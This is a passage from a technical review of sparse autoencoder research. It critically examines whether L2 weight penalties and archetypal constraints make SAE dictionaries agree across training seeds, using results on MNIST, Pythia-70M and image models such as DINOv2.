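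In a TopK SAE, a latent with a short encoder vector can still die. The SAE keeps only the $k$ largest activations, and a short encoder vector makes the latent's activation, $es$, small. Latents for rare or weak signals shrink most, so they tend to drop out of the top $k$ first. A latent that drops out on some inputs fires less often, which lowers $p$ in the formula and shrinks its encoder vector further. If it stops being selected altogether, the reconstruction error gives it no gradient, and only the penalty acts on it. Each step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ then multiplies its encoder vector by $1-2\eta\lambda$, so the vector decays towards zero. Adam, a common optimiser, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so the decay can be much faster than a small $\lambda$ suggests. An auxiliary loss that trains dead latents would counteract this decay.

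An L2 penalty doesn't favour one choice of atoms over a rotated one. Kunin and colleagues show that without a penalty, a linear autoencoder can apply any invertible linear map to its code and undo it in the decoder without changing the loss. The L2 penalty still allows rotations and reflections, because they don't change the sum of squares. Likewise, the two perpendicular atoms in a plane from the previous section have the same total squared length at every angle. If the disagreement between runs came only from such rotations, an L2 penalty would not reduce it.

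The penalty might still raise the count of shared features by removing the randomness that initialization leaves in the encoder vectors. In the one-latent model, the gradient of the reconstruction error with respect to the encoder vector always points along $v$. Without the penalty, the part of the encoder vector perpendicular to $v$ therefore keeps its random starting value. Suppose two runs start from independent random unit encoder vectors in a high-dimensional space. They end near $v+u$ and $v+u'$, where $u$ and $u'$ are nearly perpendicular to each other and to $v$. The cosine between the two encoder vectors is then about 0.5, so the strict count excludes the pair even if the decoder vectors are identical. With the penalty, $u$ and $u'$ decay and the cosine approaches 1.

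Real activations vary in many directions, and the reconstruction error constrains the encoder in most of them. The effect should therefore be weaker in practice and strongest in directions where the activations hardly vary. Jedryszek and Crook did not test this explanation, but their first set of results fits it.

### Handwritten digits

That first set comes from MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Jedryszek and Crook trained SAEs with 1,568 latents directly on the pixels, with an L1 penalty on the code. In SAEs with untied initialisation and free decoder norms, an L2 weight penalty split the latents into two groups. A small group had encoder and decoder vectors pointing in nearly the same direction, as the theorem for linear autoencoders would suggest. Plotted as images, these vectors looked like clean pen strokes and curves, whereas the latents of the unpenalised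 SAE looked like noise. In a test on 250 images, the 250 most aligned latents accounted for most of the reconstruction.

They then compared runs with three different seeds. In the rows with tied initialisation, the decoder vectors are also held at unit length, so the table doesn't show the effect of either choice alone.

| Initialisation | Weight penalty | MMCS | Decoder match above 0.7 | Shared, all latents | Shared, alive latents |
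|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untied | none | 0.240 | 3.6% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Untied | L1, $\lambda = 10^{-3}$ | 0.326 | 4.7% | 3.21% | 0.60% |
| Untied | L2, $\lambda = 10^{-5}$ | 0.506 | 7.4% | 4.91% | 2.90% |
| Tied | none | 0.478 | 48.3% | 1.74% | 1.74% |
| Tied | L1, $\lambda = 10^{-3}$ | 0.549 | 51.6% | 14.07% | 14.10% |
| Tied | L2, $\lambda = 10^{-5}$ | 0.386 | 42.9% | 12.54% | 22.50% |

With tied initialisation, adding the L2 penalty raises shared features from 1.74% to 22.50% of alive latents but lowers MMCS from 0.478 to 0.386. Dead latents explain at least part of the fall, because MMCS here averages over all latents, and a dead one has no real counterpart in the other run. Shared features make up 12.54% of all latents, so if nearly all of these shared latents are alive, about 56% of the dictionary is alive (12.54 / 22.50).

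The other part of the explanation is that MMCS uses only decoder vectors. Without a penalty, nearly half of the latents had a close decoder match in the other run, yet only 1.74% met the strict criterion, so the encoder vectors must have differed or led to different pairings. Adding L2 slightly reduced the share of close decoder matches, from 48.3% to 42.9%, while the number of shared features rose from about 27 to almost 200. The improvement therefore came from the encoder side, as the clean-up explanation predicts. One could test this explanation by correlating the codes of matched latents. If the leftover parts of the encoder vectors lie in directions nearly absent from the data, they change the weights but have little effect on the codes.

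The L1 results seem to weaken the case for L2. Jedryszek and Crook emphasise that L2 gives the highest share among alive latents, but L1 gives slightly more shared features in total, about 220, and improved every score in the table. L1's percentages for all latents and for alive ones are almost the same, which suggests that hardly any latents died. The comparison shows that a weight penalty can raise agreement on MNIST without shrinking the dictionary, but it doesn't show that L1 is better in general, because the two penalties have different strengths.

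The untied rows show a problem with the definition of an alive latent. With L2, 4.91% of all latents were shared but only 2.90% of alive ones, and the gap is wider with L1. The shared latents must therefore include many that the definition counts as dead. Without tied initialisation, a working latent's encoder and decoder vectors might not be similar enough for it to count as alive. The strict criterion may also be pairing latents that do nothing useful.

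### Pythia-70M

For the language model, Jedryszek and Crook kept tied initialisation and unit-norm decoders. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, with $k$ set to 40, 80, 150 or 320, and again used three seeds. The table compares SAEs without a penalty to SAEs with $\lambda = 10^{-4}$. The shares and the MMCS are for alive latents and are roughly the same for all four values of $k$. The counts are for $k = 40$ and follow from the shares by multiplication.

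| | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Alive latents ($k = 40$) | 16,384 | about 1,700 |
| Shared features, share | under 2% | about 35% |
| Shared features, count | fewer than 328 | about 595 |
| Decoder match above 0.7, share | under 10% | about 50% |
| Decoder match above 0.7, count | fewer than 1,640 | about 850 |
| MMCS | at most 0.32 | about 0.7 |

The share of shared features rises at least 17-fold, but the guaranteed rise in their number is less than twofold because the denominator shrinks by a factor of 9.6. The number of latents with a close decoder match may even have fallen. Jedryszek and Crook describe the share of these latents as rising almost fivefold, which puts the baseline near 10%, or about 1,600 latents, compared with 850 under the penalty.

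A latent picked at random from the penalised SAE is therefore much more likely to recur, but the penalty helps less if the goal is a long list of reproducible features.

The rule for alive latents also treats the two kinds of SAE differently. Tied initialisation starts every latent with an encoder–decoder cosine of 1. In an unpenalised SAE, a latent that never fires keeps its starting weights, so the rule counts it as alive. In a penalised SAE, the encoder vector of such a latent decays to zero and the rule excludes it. Untrained latents can therefore lower the unpenalised scores without affecting the penalised ones. The size of this effect depends on how many latents in the unpenalised SAEs never fire, and rescoring with a rule based on firing would show how large it is.

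The unpenalised SAEs agree unusually little. Their MMCS is at most 0.32, not far above the 0.20 that random dictionaries of this size would have. Lim and colleagues worked on the same layer of the same model without a weight penalty, and their average best-match cosine between seeds was 0.79. At $k = 64$, more than 5,000 of their latents had a close decoder match in both of the other runs, about six times as many as the 850 in the penalised SAE, where a match in one other run was enough to count.

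Several differences favour the SAEs of Lim and colleagues. They have half as many latents, an auxiliary loss that revives dead latents, and a shared data order, which probably makes seeds easier to match. They were also trained on a billion tokens, and far fewer of their latents were stable early in training. An L2 penalty is not necessary for high agreement on this model. It may have compensated for a problem that longer or better-tuned training would also have fixed.

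The improvement at $k = 320$ is hard to reconcile with the idea that the penalty helps training find a dictionary that the data determine. In Pythia-70M's 512 dimensions, the uniqueness theorems for sparse coding require $k$ to be at most 256. Only 1,000 to 1,700 latents survive, so about a fifth to a third of them can be active on the same token. The sparsity that those theorems rely on therefore can't explain why the runs agree in this setting.

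### Steering and orthogonality

Jedryszek and Crook also tested whether the surviving latents are more useful for steering, which means changing what a model writes by adding a latent's decoder vector to its activations:

$$r_t \leftarrow r_t + \alpha a_i .$$

Here $r_t$ is the residual stream at token $t$, $a_i$ is the decoder vector and $\alpha$ is the steering strength, set to 5. Since all decoder vectors have length one, the steering is equally strong for every latent. GPT-5.1 compared the steered text with unsteered text and rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much more closely the steered text related to the latent's explanation. A rating of 4 or 5 counted as a success.

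At $k = 40$, steering succeeded in 57 of 900 samples (6.3%) without the penalty and 72 of 555 (13.0%) with it. If the penalised SAEs had also been tested on 900 samples and the additional 345 had all failed, their success rate would have been 8.0%. The difference from 6.3% could then be due to chance ($p \approx 0.17$, even if all samples are independent). This is the worst case, but the size of the improvement depends on why the totals differ.

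The penalty also appeared to make a latent's explanation a better guide to whether steering would work. The rank correlation between a latent's interpretability score and its steering success was 0.060 without the penalty and 0.144 with it. Jedryszek and Crook point out that only the second is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two correlations differ, and comparing them directly gives $p \approx 0.12$. The reported significance levels match what 900 and 555 independent observations would give. If some of those samples came from the same latent and tended to succeed or fail together, the evidence is weaker. Even a correlation of 0.144 accounts for only about 2% of the variation in ranks.

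Jedryszek and Crook had expected the penalty to improve steering by making the decoder vectors more orthogonal, so that pushing along one direction would disturb others less. They measured the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder vectors in the same SAE. At $k = 40$, the penalty lowered it from 0.043 to 0.036 over all latents, but most of that change came from dead latents. Among alive latents, it was 0.042, almost the same as without the penalty. At $k = 320$, it was 0.028 among alive latents, compared with 0.035 for the unpenalised dictionary.

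Random directions in 512 dimensions also have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.035. The unpenalised dictionary at $k = 320$ is therefore no more orthogonal than a random one, as we would expect if many of its latents had barely trained. The latents that remain under the penalty at that $k$ are more orthogonal than random directions, so the penalty does more there than delete latents at random. But the steering experiment used $k = 40$, where the penalty hardly changed orthogonality.

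They therefore attribute the better steering at $k = 40$ to pruning, and suggest that the penalty removes redundant directions that could cause off-target effects. But their steering formula uses only one decoder vector, and the other latents play no part in the model's computation, so deleting them can't reduce interference. Pruning can still raise the average success rate by changing which latents are available to sample. The unpenalised SAE has 16,384 latents, many of them probably rarely active or barely trained, while those left in the penalised SAE have already been selected for their usefulness in reconstruction. A fairer comparison would sample from the 1,700 latents of the unpenalised SAE that contribute most to its reconstruction.

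### Does the penalty only select a smaller dictionary?

Jedryszek and Crook ask whether the penalty is just an indirect way of choosing a smaller dictionary, and answer "partially yes". They add that the surviving features don't look like the broad, high-variance directions that simply compressing the data would give, because these features recur across seeds and are easier to steer with. But the features of a small unpenalised SAE might have both properties too.

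The obvious control is an unpenalised SAE with about 1,700 latents and the same $k$. Jedryszek and Crook suggest this comparison as a next step but did not run it, and no later study appears to have done so. If the small SAE matched as well across seeds as the penalised one, the penalty's benefit would come from finding a suitable dictionary size. If it matched less well, starting with many latents and discarding most of them would itself improve matching. A large dictionary offers many random starting directions for each signal, and the penalty may keep the best-placed one and remove the others.

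The reported figures imply that the L2 penalty does more than delete latents. It must also change what the remaining latents learn or how well their encoder vectors match. The unpenalised SAEs at $k = 40$ have fewer than 328 shared features, so even if deletion left 1,700 latents that included every shared one, at most 328 of them, or 19%, would be shared. In the penalised SAEs, about 35% are shared.

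Having fewer latents could itself cause such a change during training. A TopK SAE activates up to $k$ latents on every token, however many are alive. With $k = 40$, the average latent fires on about 0.24% of tokens if 16,384 are alive and about 2.4% if 1,700 are. Each remaining latent therefore trains on about ten times as many examples, and latents that fire often tend to agree better across seeds. A small SAE would have the same advantage without any penalty. Small dictionaries were also easier to learn in the synthetic tests of *Beyond SAEs*, where TopK recovered a true dictionary of about 3,000 atoms almost perfectly but hardly recovered one of about 12,000.

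On MNIST, the L1 penalty raised the number of shared features eightfold with almost no dead latents, so a smaller dictionary can't explain the increase. But those SAEs worked on pixels and did not use TopK. The effect of L2 also depends on the architecture. When Jedryszek and Crook applied L2 to BatchTopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, the cosines between encoder and decoder vectors shifted downwards overall instead of splitting into an aligned group and a dead one. They measured agreement between seeds only for TopK, so no one knows whether the penalty improves agreement for BatchTopK.

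In other methods too, agreement can be high even when most of a dictionary is lost, so *Beyond SAEs* also reports the share of usable atoms, those that are neither dead nor near-copies of each other. One variant of the paper's own method reached a matched decoder cosine of 0.84 on the image model CLIP with only 25% of its atoms usable. Adding a term that discouraged near-copies raised the usable share to nearly 100%, and agreement fell to 0.70. For the penalised SAE on Pythia-70M at $k = 40$, the usable share is at most about 10%.

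Jedryszek and Crook suggest, based on the small number of surviving features, that the number one can reliably recover may be far smaller than the size of a typical dictionary. They cite *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, in which Martin-Linares and Ling (2025) used a different method, starting with about 65,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and ending with a core of 197 features.

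Their method repeats a cycle of training and selection. After training a Matryoshka SAE, they score each latent in its smallest nested dictionary by how strongly it affects the language model's next-token loss. The score is the latent's activation multiplied by the gradient of the loss along its decoder vector. They keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score and copy their encoder vectors into a new SAE. They then freeze those vectors, reset everything else and train again. They ran seven cycles, and the 197 features are the ones they selected in both of the last two.

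This is weak evidence about how many features independent runs would find. Because the encoder vectors carry over unchanged from one cycle to the next, a feature can persist without any run having rediscovered it. Martin-Linares and Ling did check that the core is useful to a new SAE. When they froze 197 random encoder vectors instead, the SAE gradually stopped using them during training, but it kept using the distilled ones. This doesn't show that runs started from scratch would find the same features. The size of the core also depends on choices such as the 90% threshold and the sparsity level. They settled on $k = 320$ after shorter trials in which few features carried over between cycles when $k$ was between 20 and 80, and training could collapse at 640.

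Direct counts across seeds are much higher than the size of either small set, with thousands of stable latents in the SAEs of Lim and colleagues and in those of Gerasimov and colleagues. The 595 shared features under L2 are therefore better understood as a result of that training recipe and a strict matching rule than as an estimate of how many recoverable features the model has.

Measuring agreement between seeds at several penalty strengths would help to separate the explanations. If the penalty works by shrinking the dictionary, agreement should rise only as latents die. If it works by removing leftover noise from the encoder vectors, a weaker penalty might raise agreement while most latents stay alive. Jedryszek and Crook trained SAEs with six values of $\lambda$, from zero to $10^{-4}$, and evaluated them on standard SAE benchmarks, but they measured agreement only at the two extremes.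 They have released their code and trained SAEs, so other researchers could fill in the missing values fairly easily.

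## How the archetypal constraint anchors a dictionary to data

The archetypal constraint limits where each atom can lie by requiring it to be a weighted average of real activations, whereas an L2 penalty limits how large an SAE's weights can grow. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) introduced the constraint for SAEs on image models in *Archetypal SAE*, and reported that it raised agreement between seeds from 0.54 to 0.93 with almost no loss in reconstruction. They argue that atoms tied to the data can vary less from seed to seed. This explanation is less convincing than the results, because if the activations average to zero, a TopK SAE with the constraint can still compute anything it could compute without it.

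### Archetypal analysis

The idea behind the archetypal constraint comes from statistics. In *Archetypal Analysis*, Cutler and Breiman (1994) used six head measurements from each of 200 Swiss soldiers, collected to help the army design face masks. They wanted to describe every real head as a mixture of a few pure types. Principal component analysis, the usual way to summarise such data, gave patterns that no head could have, some with a negative distance between two points on the head.

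Cutler and Breiman therefore required the pure types, or archetypes, to be mixtures of the data. If $x_i$ is a data point and $z_k$ an archetype, then

$$x_i \approx \sum_k \alpha_{ik}\, z_k, \qquad z_k = \sum_j \beta_{kj}\, x_j,$$

where all weights are non-negative, the $\alpha_{ik}$ for each data point sum to one, and so do the $\beta_{kj}$ for each archetype. The method chooses both sets of weights to minimise the total squared error.

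The set of all such weighted averages is the convex hull of the data. In two dimensions, this is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A single archetype fits best at the mean, but with more than one, some best set always lies on the boundary of the hull. The archetypes therefore tend to be extreme cases, and a few outliers can move them a long way.

Archetypes built from data can still depend on the starting point. Cutler and Breiman's algorithm alternates between finding the best $\alpha$ for given archetypes and the best archetypes for given $\alpha$. They prove that the second step generally has a unique answer, but the two steps together can stop in a local optimum. With two archetypes, all 500 random starts reached the best solution on each of three data sets. With five archetypes, still far fewer than the thousands of atoms in an SAE, 73% of starts on the head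 measurements ended in a worse solution, as did 45% on air-pollution data and 76% on data from a fusion reactor.

Later work gives more reason to expect a single best answer. *Archetypal analysis for machine learning and data mining* claims that the method is unique in the way singular value decomposition is, and Javadi and Montanari (2019) study a related method whose decomposition is generally unique. But both methods write each data point as an average of a small number of archetypes, and an archetypal SAE does not.

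### Building the SAE dictionary

Fel and colleagues change only the decoder, so the constraint works with TopK or any other activation function. They build the dictionary $D$, with one atom in each row, as follows:

1. Cluster the activations with k-means and store the $r$ centroids as the rows of a matrix $C$, which stays fixed from then on.
2. Write the dictionary as $D = WC$, where $W$ has $m$ rows of non-negative weights and each row sums to one. This is the archetypal SAE, or A-SAE.
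3. For the relaxed version, RA-SAE, add a small correction to each atom, so that $D = WC + \Lambda$.
4. Train $W$, $\Lambda$ and an ordinary encoder together to reconstruct the activations.

At each training step, the code sets any negative entry of $W$ to zero and divides each row by its sum. It also shortens any row of $\Lambda$ that is longer than the relaxation bound $\delta$. At the start, $\Lambda$ is zero and $W$ is the identity matrix, so atom $i$ begins at centroid $i$. Runs with the same centroids therefore start with the same dictionary, and Brzozowski and Chung base their objection on this.

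Centroids make the method practical by reducing the size of $W$. Fel and colleagues trained on ImageNet, whose roughly 1.28 million photographs give about 250 million activation vectors in the image model DINOv2. If each atom had one weight for every activation, a dictionary of 3,840 atoms would need a $W$ with about $10^{12}$ entries. With 32,000 centroids, it needs 123 million, which is still about 40 times as many as in an unconstrained decoder of the same size.

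Using k-means also changes what the atoms are anchored to. $C$ would have to include the data's extreme points to match the full convex hull, but centroids are averages and normally lie well inside it. Fel and colleagues tried four alternatives, one that computed the convex hull in ten dimensions and three that used outlier detection, but k-means worked best. The resulting atoms are averages of typical activations rather than the extreme cases that Cutler and Breiman looked for. The correction $\Lambda$ restores some of the range that the extreme points would have provided.

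The paper and its code define $\delta$ differently. The paper bounds the squared norm of the whole matrix, $\|\Lambda\|_2^2 \le \delta$, whereas the code bounds the norm of each row, $\|\Lambda_i\|_2 \le \delta$, as do Brzozowski and Chung. If the norm in the paper's formula covers all entries of the matrix, then with $\delta = 1$ and 2,000 atoms, the typical correction to an atom is at most 0.022, while the code allows every atom a correction of length 1. The values of $\delta$ below follow the code.

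### Which directions the constraint excludes

Archetypal analysis restricts both the archetypes and the mixtures, but A-SAE restricts only the atoms. Its codes are non-negative but need not sum to one, so a reconstruction can lie outside the convex hull of the data. It still stays inside the conic hull, the set of all sums of data points with non-negative weights. Fel and colleagues consider this an advantage because an atom that points away from all data may not correspond to any mechanism in the network.

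A true feature can lie outside the cone, however, if it never occurs alone. Suppose a network has three perpendicular features of length one, $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$, and exactly two are present in every activation. The data are then $f_1+f_2$, $f_1+f_3$ and $f_2+f_3$. To isolate the first feature, one has to subtract:

$$f_1 = \tfrac12\big[(f_1+f_2) + (f_1+f_3) - (f_2+f_3)\big].$$

The cone allows no negative weights. The closest direction to $f_1$ inside it is $2f_1+f_2+f_3$, which has a cosine of only 0.82 with $f_1$. More generally, if every combination of $k$ out of $n$ perpendicular features occurs, and all have equal strength, the best cosine is

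$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (k-1)^2/(n-1)}}.$$

For 20 active features out of 768, this is again 0.82. Real features vary in strength, and an activation dominated by one feature would bring the cone closer to that feature. Still, a dictionary can stay close to the data without being close to the features.

Subtracting the mean from the activations removes this problem but also most of the constraint. The average of the centroids, weighted by cluster size, is then zero, so the origin is a mixture of all the centroids with positive weights. If the centroids span the whole space, their hull contains a small ball around the origin, and an atom short enough to fit inside the ball can point in any direction.

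Shrinking all of a TopK SAE's atoms by the same factor and enlarging its codes to match leaves its reconstructions unchanged, so short atoms do not limit what it can reconstruct. A-SAE can therefore represent any dictionary that unconstrained training might produce, up to overall scale. If the constraint makes runs agree on centred data, it must do so by changing the course of training, for instance by starting it at the centroids, rather than by excluding other dictionaries.

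It is unclear whether the published results used centred data. Fel and colleagues write that they standardised each coordinate, which would centre the data, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or the accompanying software library. Without centring, the constraint excludes directions, but the common offset of the activations also inflates cosine similarities between atoms.

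### Gradients, and a theorem about perturbed data

Fel and colleagues also argue that ordinary training can pull atoms off the data. Let the rows of $A$ be the activations and the rows of $Z$ their codes. A gradient step on the reconstruction error changes an unconstrained dictionary in the direction

$$\Delta D \;\propto\; Z^{\mathsf T}A - Z^{\mathsf T}Z\,D.$$

The first term pulls each atom towards a non-negative combination of the activations on which its latent fires. The second term depends on the current atoms, and therefore on the seed. Fel and colleagues suggest that the second term may dominate when the codes vary enough, which would explain why the atoms of ordinary SAEs drift and why dictionaries trained from different seeds differ.

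The two terms must balance by the end of training, though. If the decoder norms are free and $Z^{\mathsf T}Z$ has an inverse, the gradient is zero only when

$$D = (Z^{\mathsf T}Z)^{-1}Z^{\mathsf T}A.$$

So the atoms of an ordinary SAE are also weighted sums of activations, but some of the weights can be negative. If part of an atom is perpendicular to every activation, the first term doesn't affect that part, and the second term shrinks it whenever the latent is active. Gradients can therefore move atoms out of the cone but not out of the span of the activations. Leaving the cone isn't necessarily a fault, since isolating $f_1$ in the example above requires negative weights.

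The formal support for stability is a proposition in the paper's Appendix E. It compares two archetypal dictionaries, $D = WA$ and $D' = W'A'$, built from data sets whose difference has a norm of at most $\varepsilon$. For any two weight matrices with non-negative rows that sum to one,

$$\|D-D'\|_F \;\le\; \sqrt{m}\,\varepsilon + 2\sqrt{m}\,\min\big(\|A\|_F, \|A'\|_F\big).$$

Only the first term becomes small when the data sets are similar. The second term allows for a difference between $W$ and $W'$ without assuming anything about how training produced them. Changing the seed does not change the data, so $\varepsilon = 0$ and only the second term remains.

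That term is too large for the bound to limit how much dictionaries differ across seeds. For 250 million activations of equal length $\ell$, the norm $\|A\|_F$ is about $15{,}800\,\ell$, so the bound allows corresponding atoms to be some $32{,}000\,\ell$ apart. But no two points in the convex hull can be more than $2\ell$ apart, so any two archetypal dictionaries satisfy the bound, even unrelated ones. A useful theorem would have to show that training from different seeds leads to similar products $WC$.

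There is no general reason why the archetypal constraint should fix the directions of a dictionary's atoms. In the earlier example of activations spread evenly over a plane, the convex hull is a disc, which is the same at every angle, so the constraint doesn't help fix the angle of the two atoms.

The appendix also has results on the rank of the dictionary $D$ and its distance from the data. The rank of $D$ can't exceed that of the data, but this restricts $D$ only if the data span fewer than $d$ dimensions, since no set of $d$-dimensional vectors has a rank above $d$. The result on distance assumes that the activations mixed into an atom are perpendicular to each other. K-means groups similar activations together, so even an atom that stays at its centroid violates this assumption.

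### How far δ lets atoms move

If the products $WC$ do agree, $\delta$ limits how much the correction can separate two runs. Suppose that both runs have the same averaged part $v$ for some atom, and that its length is 5. With $\delta = 1$, the correction can turn the atom away from $v$ by at most $\arcsin(1/5)$, or about 11.5 degrees. If the two runs turn it in opposite directions, their atoms are about 23 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.92. For any $\delta$ up to the length of $v$, the guarantee is

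$$\cos(a, a') \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{2\delta^2}{\|v\|^2}.$$

The effect of $\delta$ therefore depends on the length of the averaged part, so the same $\delta$ can loosen the constraint much more for one model than for another. At $\delta = 1$, the guaranteed cosine falls to 0.5 for a length of 2, and there is no guarantee for a length of 1. Standardised activations in 768 dimensions typically have a length of about 28, and even an average half as long guarantees a cosine of 0.99.

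The guarantee holds only if $W$ is the same in both runs. If an atom is at one centroid in the first run and at a perpendicular centroid in the second, the cosine between its two versions is zero even with $\delta = 0$. Hungarian matching might pair the atom with a more similar one from the other run, but the constraint doesn't ensure that one exists.

Fel and colleagues tested several values of $\delta$ and found that the relaxation let the archetypal SAE reconstruct about as well as an unconstrained TopK SAE while stability remained high. The bound on $\Lambda$ can explain this observed stability only if the training runs also ended with similar products $WC$.

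### Stability on image models

Their main comparison uses dictionaries of 2,000 atoms on DINOv2, with 90% of the latents inactive on a typical input. To measure stability, they trained each method four times, changing only the seed, and averaged the Hungarian similarity between runs, ignoring the signs of atoms.

| Method | $R^2$ (%) | Stability | Distance from data | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
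| ReLU SAE with L1 | 83.94 | 0.710 | 0.451 | 86.8 |
| TopK SAE | 89.52 | 0.542 | 0.551 | 141.6 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 89.92 | 0.539 | 0.551 | 128.0 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.43 | 0.925 | 0.430 | 5.4 |
| Convex NMF | 55.48 | 0.933 | 0.087 | 6.7 |
| RA-SAE | 89.34 | 0.927 | 0.060 | 5.9 |

The distance from data is one minus the average cosine between an atom and the nearest real activation. RA-SAE is as stable as the older methods semi-NMF and convex NMF, which are variants of non-negative matrix factorisation. It reconstructs activations almost as accurately as TopK, with an $R^2$ 0.18 percentage points lower. Fel and colleagues found a similar advantage when they compared the archetypal SAE with five other methods on four image models, at five levels of sparsity each.

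Fel and colleagues suggest that a score near 0.5 means about half the concepts recur and the rest are new, though an average alone can't show that. As an example of the disagreement, they compare two runs of an ordinary SAE on the class "rabbit". The second most important concept in one run had a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with its closest match in the other.

TopK may also be at a disadvantage in this setting. About 200 of the 2,000 latents are active at once, and agreement between TopK runs on language models generally falls when $k$ is large. The L1 SAE scores well above TopK here, as Paulo and Belrose found on GPT-2.

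Semi-NMF is as stable as RA-SAE, even though it keeps the codes non-negative but lets the atoms lie anywhere. Its atoms are nearly as far from the data as those of the L1 SAE. A dictionary can therefore be highly reproducible without an archetypal constraint, which is a problem for the idea that anchoring produces the stability. However, semi-NMF achieves this stability with much worse reconstruction.

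The three stable methods all have a very low stable rank, which is the sum of a dictionary's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The inverse of the stable rank is the share of the atoms' total squared length that lies along a single direction. This share is 17% for RA-SAE and 0.7% for TopK. Fel and colleagues interpret a low stable rank as a sign of useful structure, such as broader concepts that group the atoms. A low stable rank could also come from a common offset, if the activations were not centred.

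Such an offset would account for little of the difference in stability. If every atom had the same component along the shared direction, the remaining parts of matched atoms would still need an average cosine of about 0.91 to produce the stability score of 0.927. Most of the agreement between RA-SAE runs therefore comes from the parts that vary from atom to atom.

RA-SAE's concepts are often easy to recognise. Among 16,000 atoms for DINOv2, Fel and colleagues describe one that responds to the shadows of dogs, one that responds to barbers but not their customers, and one that responds to the edges of petals. For rabbits, they found separate concepts for ears, faces and paws, while the TopK SAE's concepts were less distinct. These are selected examples, and ordinary SAEs also produce many interpretable latents that don't recur across seeds.

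### Recovering objects from collages

Stability alone can't show that a dictionary is right, so Fel and colleagues designed two tests with known answers. The first, the soft identifiability benchmark, tests whether an SAE can tell apart objects that always appear in groups. It has twelve sets of 9 to 20 AI-generated objects, such as gems, cocktails or birds. Each image is a collage of four different objects from one set. An image model turns each collage into a pooled activation vector, and the SAE trains on 2,000 of these vectors with as many latents as the set has objects.

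For each object $j$, the score is the accuracy of the best detector that consists of one latent and one threshold:

$$\text{accuracy}_j = \max_{i,\,\lambda}\; P\big(\mathbf{1}\{z_i > \lambda\} = y_j\big),$$

where $y_j$ is one if the object is in the image and zero otherwise. TopK SAEs averaged between 0.81 and 0.83 on four image models, A-SAE between 0.95 and 0.96, and RA-SAE between 0.94 and 0.96.

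These scores understate the advantage. With 20 objects, each one is absent from 80% of the collages, so a detector that never fires scores 0.80. With 9 objects, it scores 0.56. The TopK SAEs do little better than such a detector on the larger sets, while the archetypal versions detect most objects. The relaxation doesn't improve the scores, since A-SAE scores slightly higher than RA-SAE on all four models.

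But the test is weak evidence about how well an SAE recovers a language model's features. It uses at most 20 concepts, far fewer than the number of activation dimensions, so there is no need for superposition. The SAE is also given the number of concepts, which nobody knows for a language model. Finally, the test scores the codes rather than the atoms, so an SAE could get a perfect score even if its atoms were inaccurate. In an idealised version with 20 perpendicular, equally strong objects and no centring, the formula for the cone limits the cosine between an atom and its object's true direction to 0.82, but the encoder could still detect the object perfectly.

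### Matching a classifier's directions

The second test, the plausibility benchmark, compares atoms with directions that an image classifier is known to use. The classifier's final layer has a weight vector for each class, and an activation counts towards a class to the extent that it points along that vector. The plausibility score is the similarity between each class vector and its most similar atom, averaged over all classes. It is one if every class vector has an exactly aligned atom.

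| Model | Dictionary | 512 atoms | 4,000 | 8,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | TopK | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| ConvNeXt | $\delta = 0$ | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| ConvNeXt | $\delta = 0.1$ | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| ConvNeXt | $\delta = 1$ | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| ViT | TopK | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| ViT | $\delta = 0$ | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| ViT | $\delta = 0.1$ | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
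| ViT | $\delta = 1$ | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| ResNet | TopK | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| ResNet | $\delta = 0$ | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| ResNet | $\delta = 1$ | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

No value of $\delta$ is best everywhere. On ConvNeXt, the strict constraint scores highest at 512 atoms, where $\delta = 1$ does worse than a plain TopK SAE. The order reverses between 4,000 and 8,000 atoms, and at 32,000 $\delta = 1$ is well ahead. On ViT, the best value changes from 0.1 to 1 as the dictionary grows, while on ResNet $\delta$ hardly matters. Dictionary size may matter because ImageNet has 1,000 classes. Atoms in a larger dictionary can specialise, but with only 512, several classes have to share an atom, and training may use the freedom of a looser constraint to reduce the error on all of them at once instead of aligning the atom with any one class.

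The archetypal versions also start with an advantage on this test. To classify well, a class vector has to point towards the activations of its class, and a centroid is an average of similar activations. Atoms that begin at centroids may therefore score well before any training. Scoring the centroids alone would show how much the SAE adds.

For a language model, the closest counterpart to the class vectors would be the output layer's weight vectors for individual tokens. Atoms that matched them would show which tokens the model is about to produce. But most SAE research on language models is about features in the middle layers, such as the one for Arabic script, and there is no list of correct directions to compare those features with.

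## Whether the constraint or the shared starting point produces the agreement

In the published experiments, archetypal SAEs differ from ordinary ones in that a constraint keeps their atoms near averages of the data and every run starts from the same atoms. Fel and colleagues attribute the agreement between runs to the constraint, while Brzozowski and Chung attribute it to the shared start. When Brzozowski and Chung gave ordinary SAEs the same starting atoms, two runs agreed better than two archetypal runs did. A shared start is therefore enough to produce high agreement, but it is less clear whether the constraint would help runs that start from different atoms.

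### Identical dictionaries before training

An archetypal SAE's dictionary is $D = WC + \Lambda$. $W$ starts as the identity and $\Lambda$ as zero, so the dictionary starts as the centroids in $C$, and two runs that share $C$ start with identical dictionaries. The encoder's initial weights and the batch order still differ, but they affect the dictionary only through the gradients.

In an ordinary SAE, a new seed also gives the decoder new random weights. Fel and colleagues describe their comparison as "altering only the random seed", but a new seed changes less in an archetypal SAE than in the others. Brzozowski and Chung compiled the first three rows of this table, and the other rows come from the studies' own descriptions.

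| Study | Initial decoder differs between runs | Batches differ between runs |
|---|---|---|
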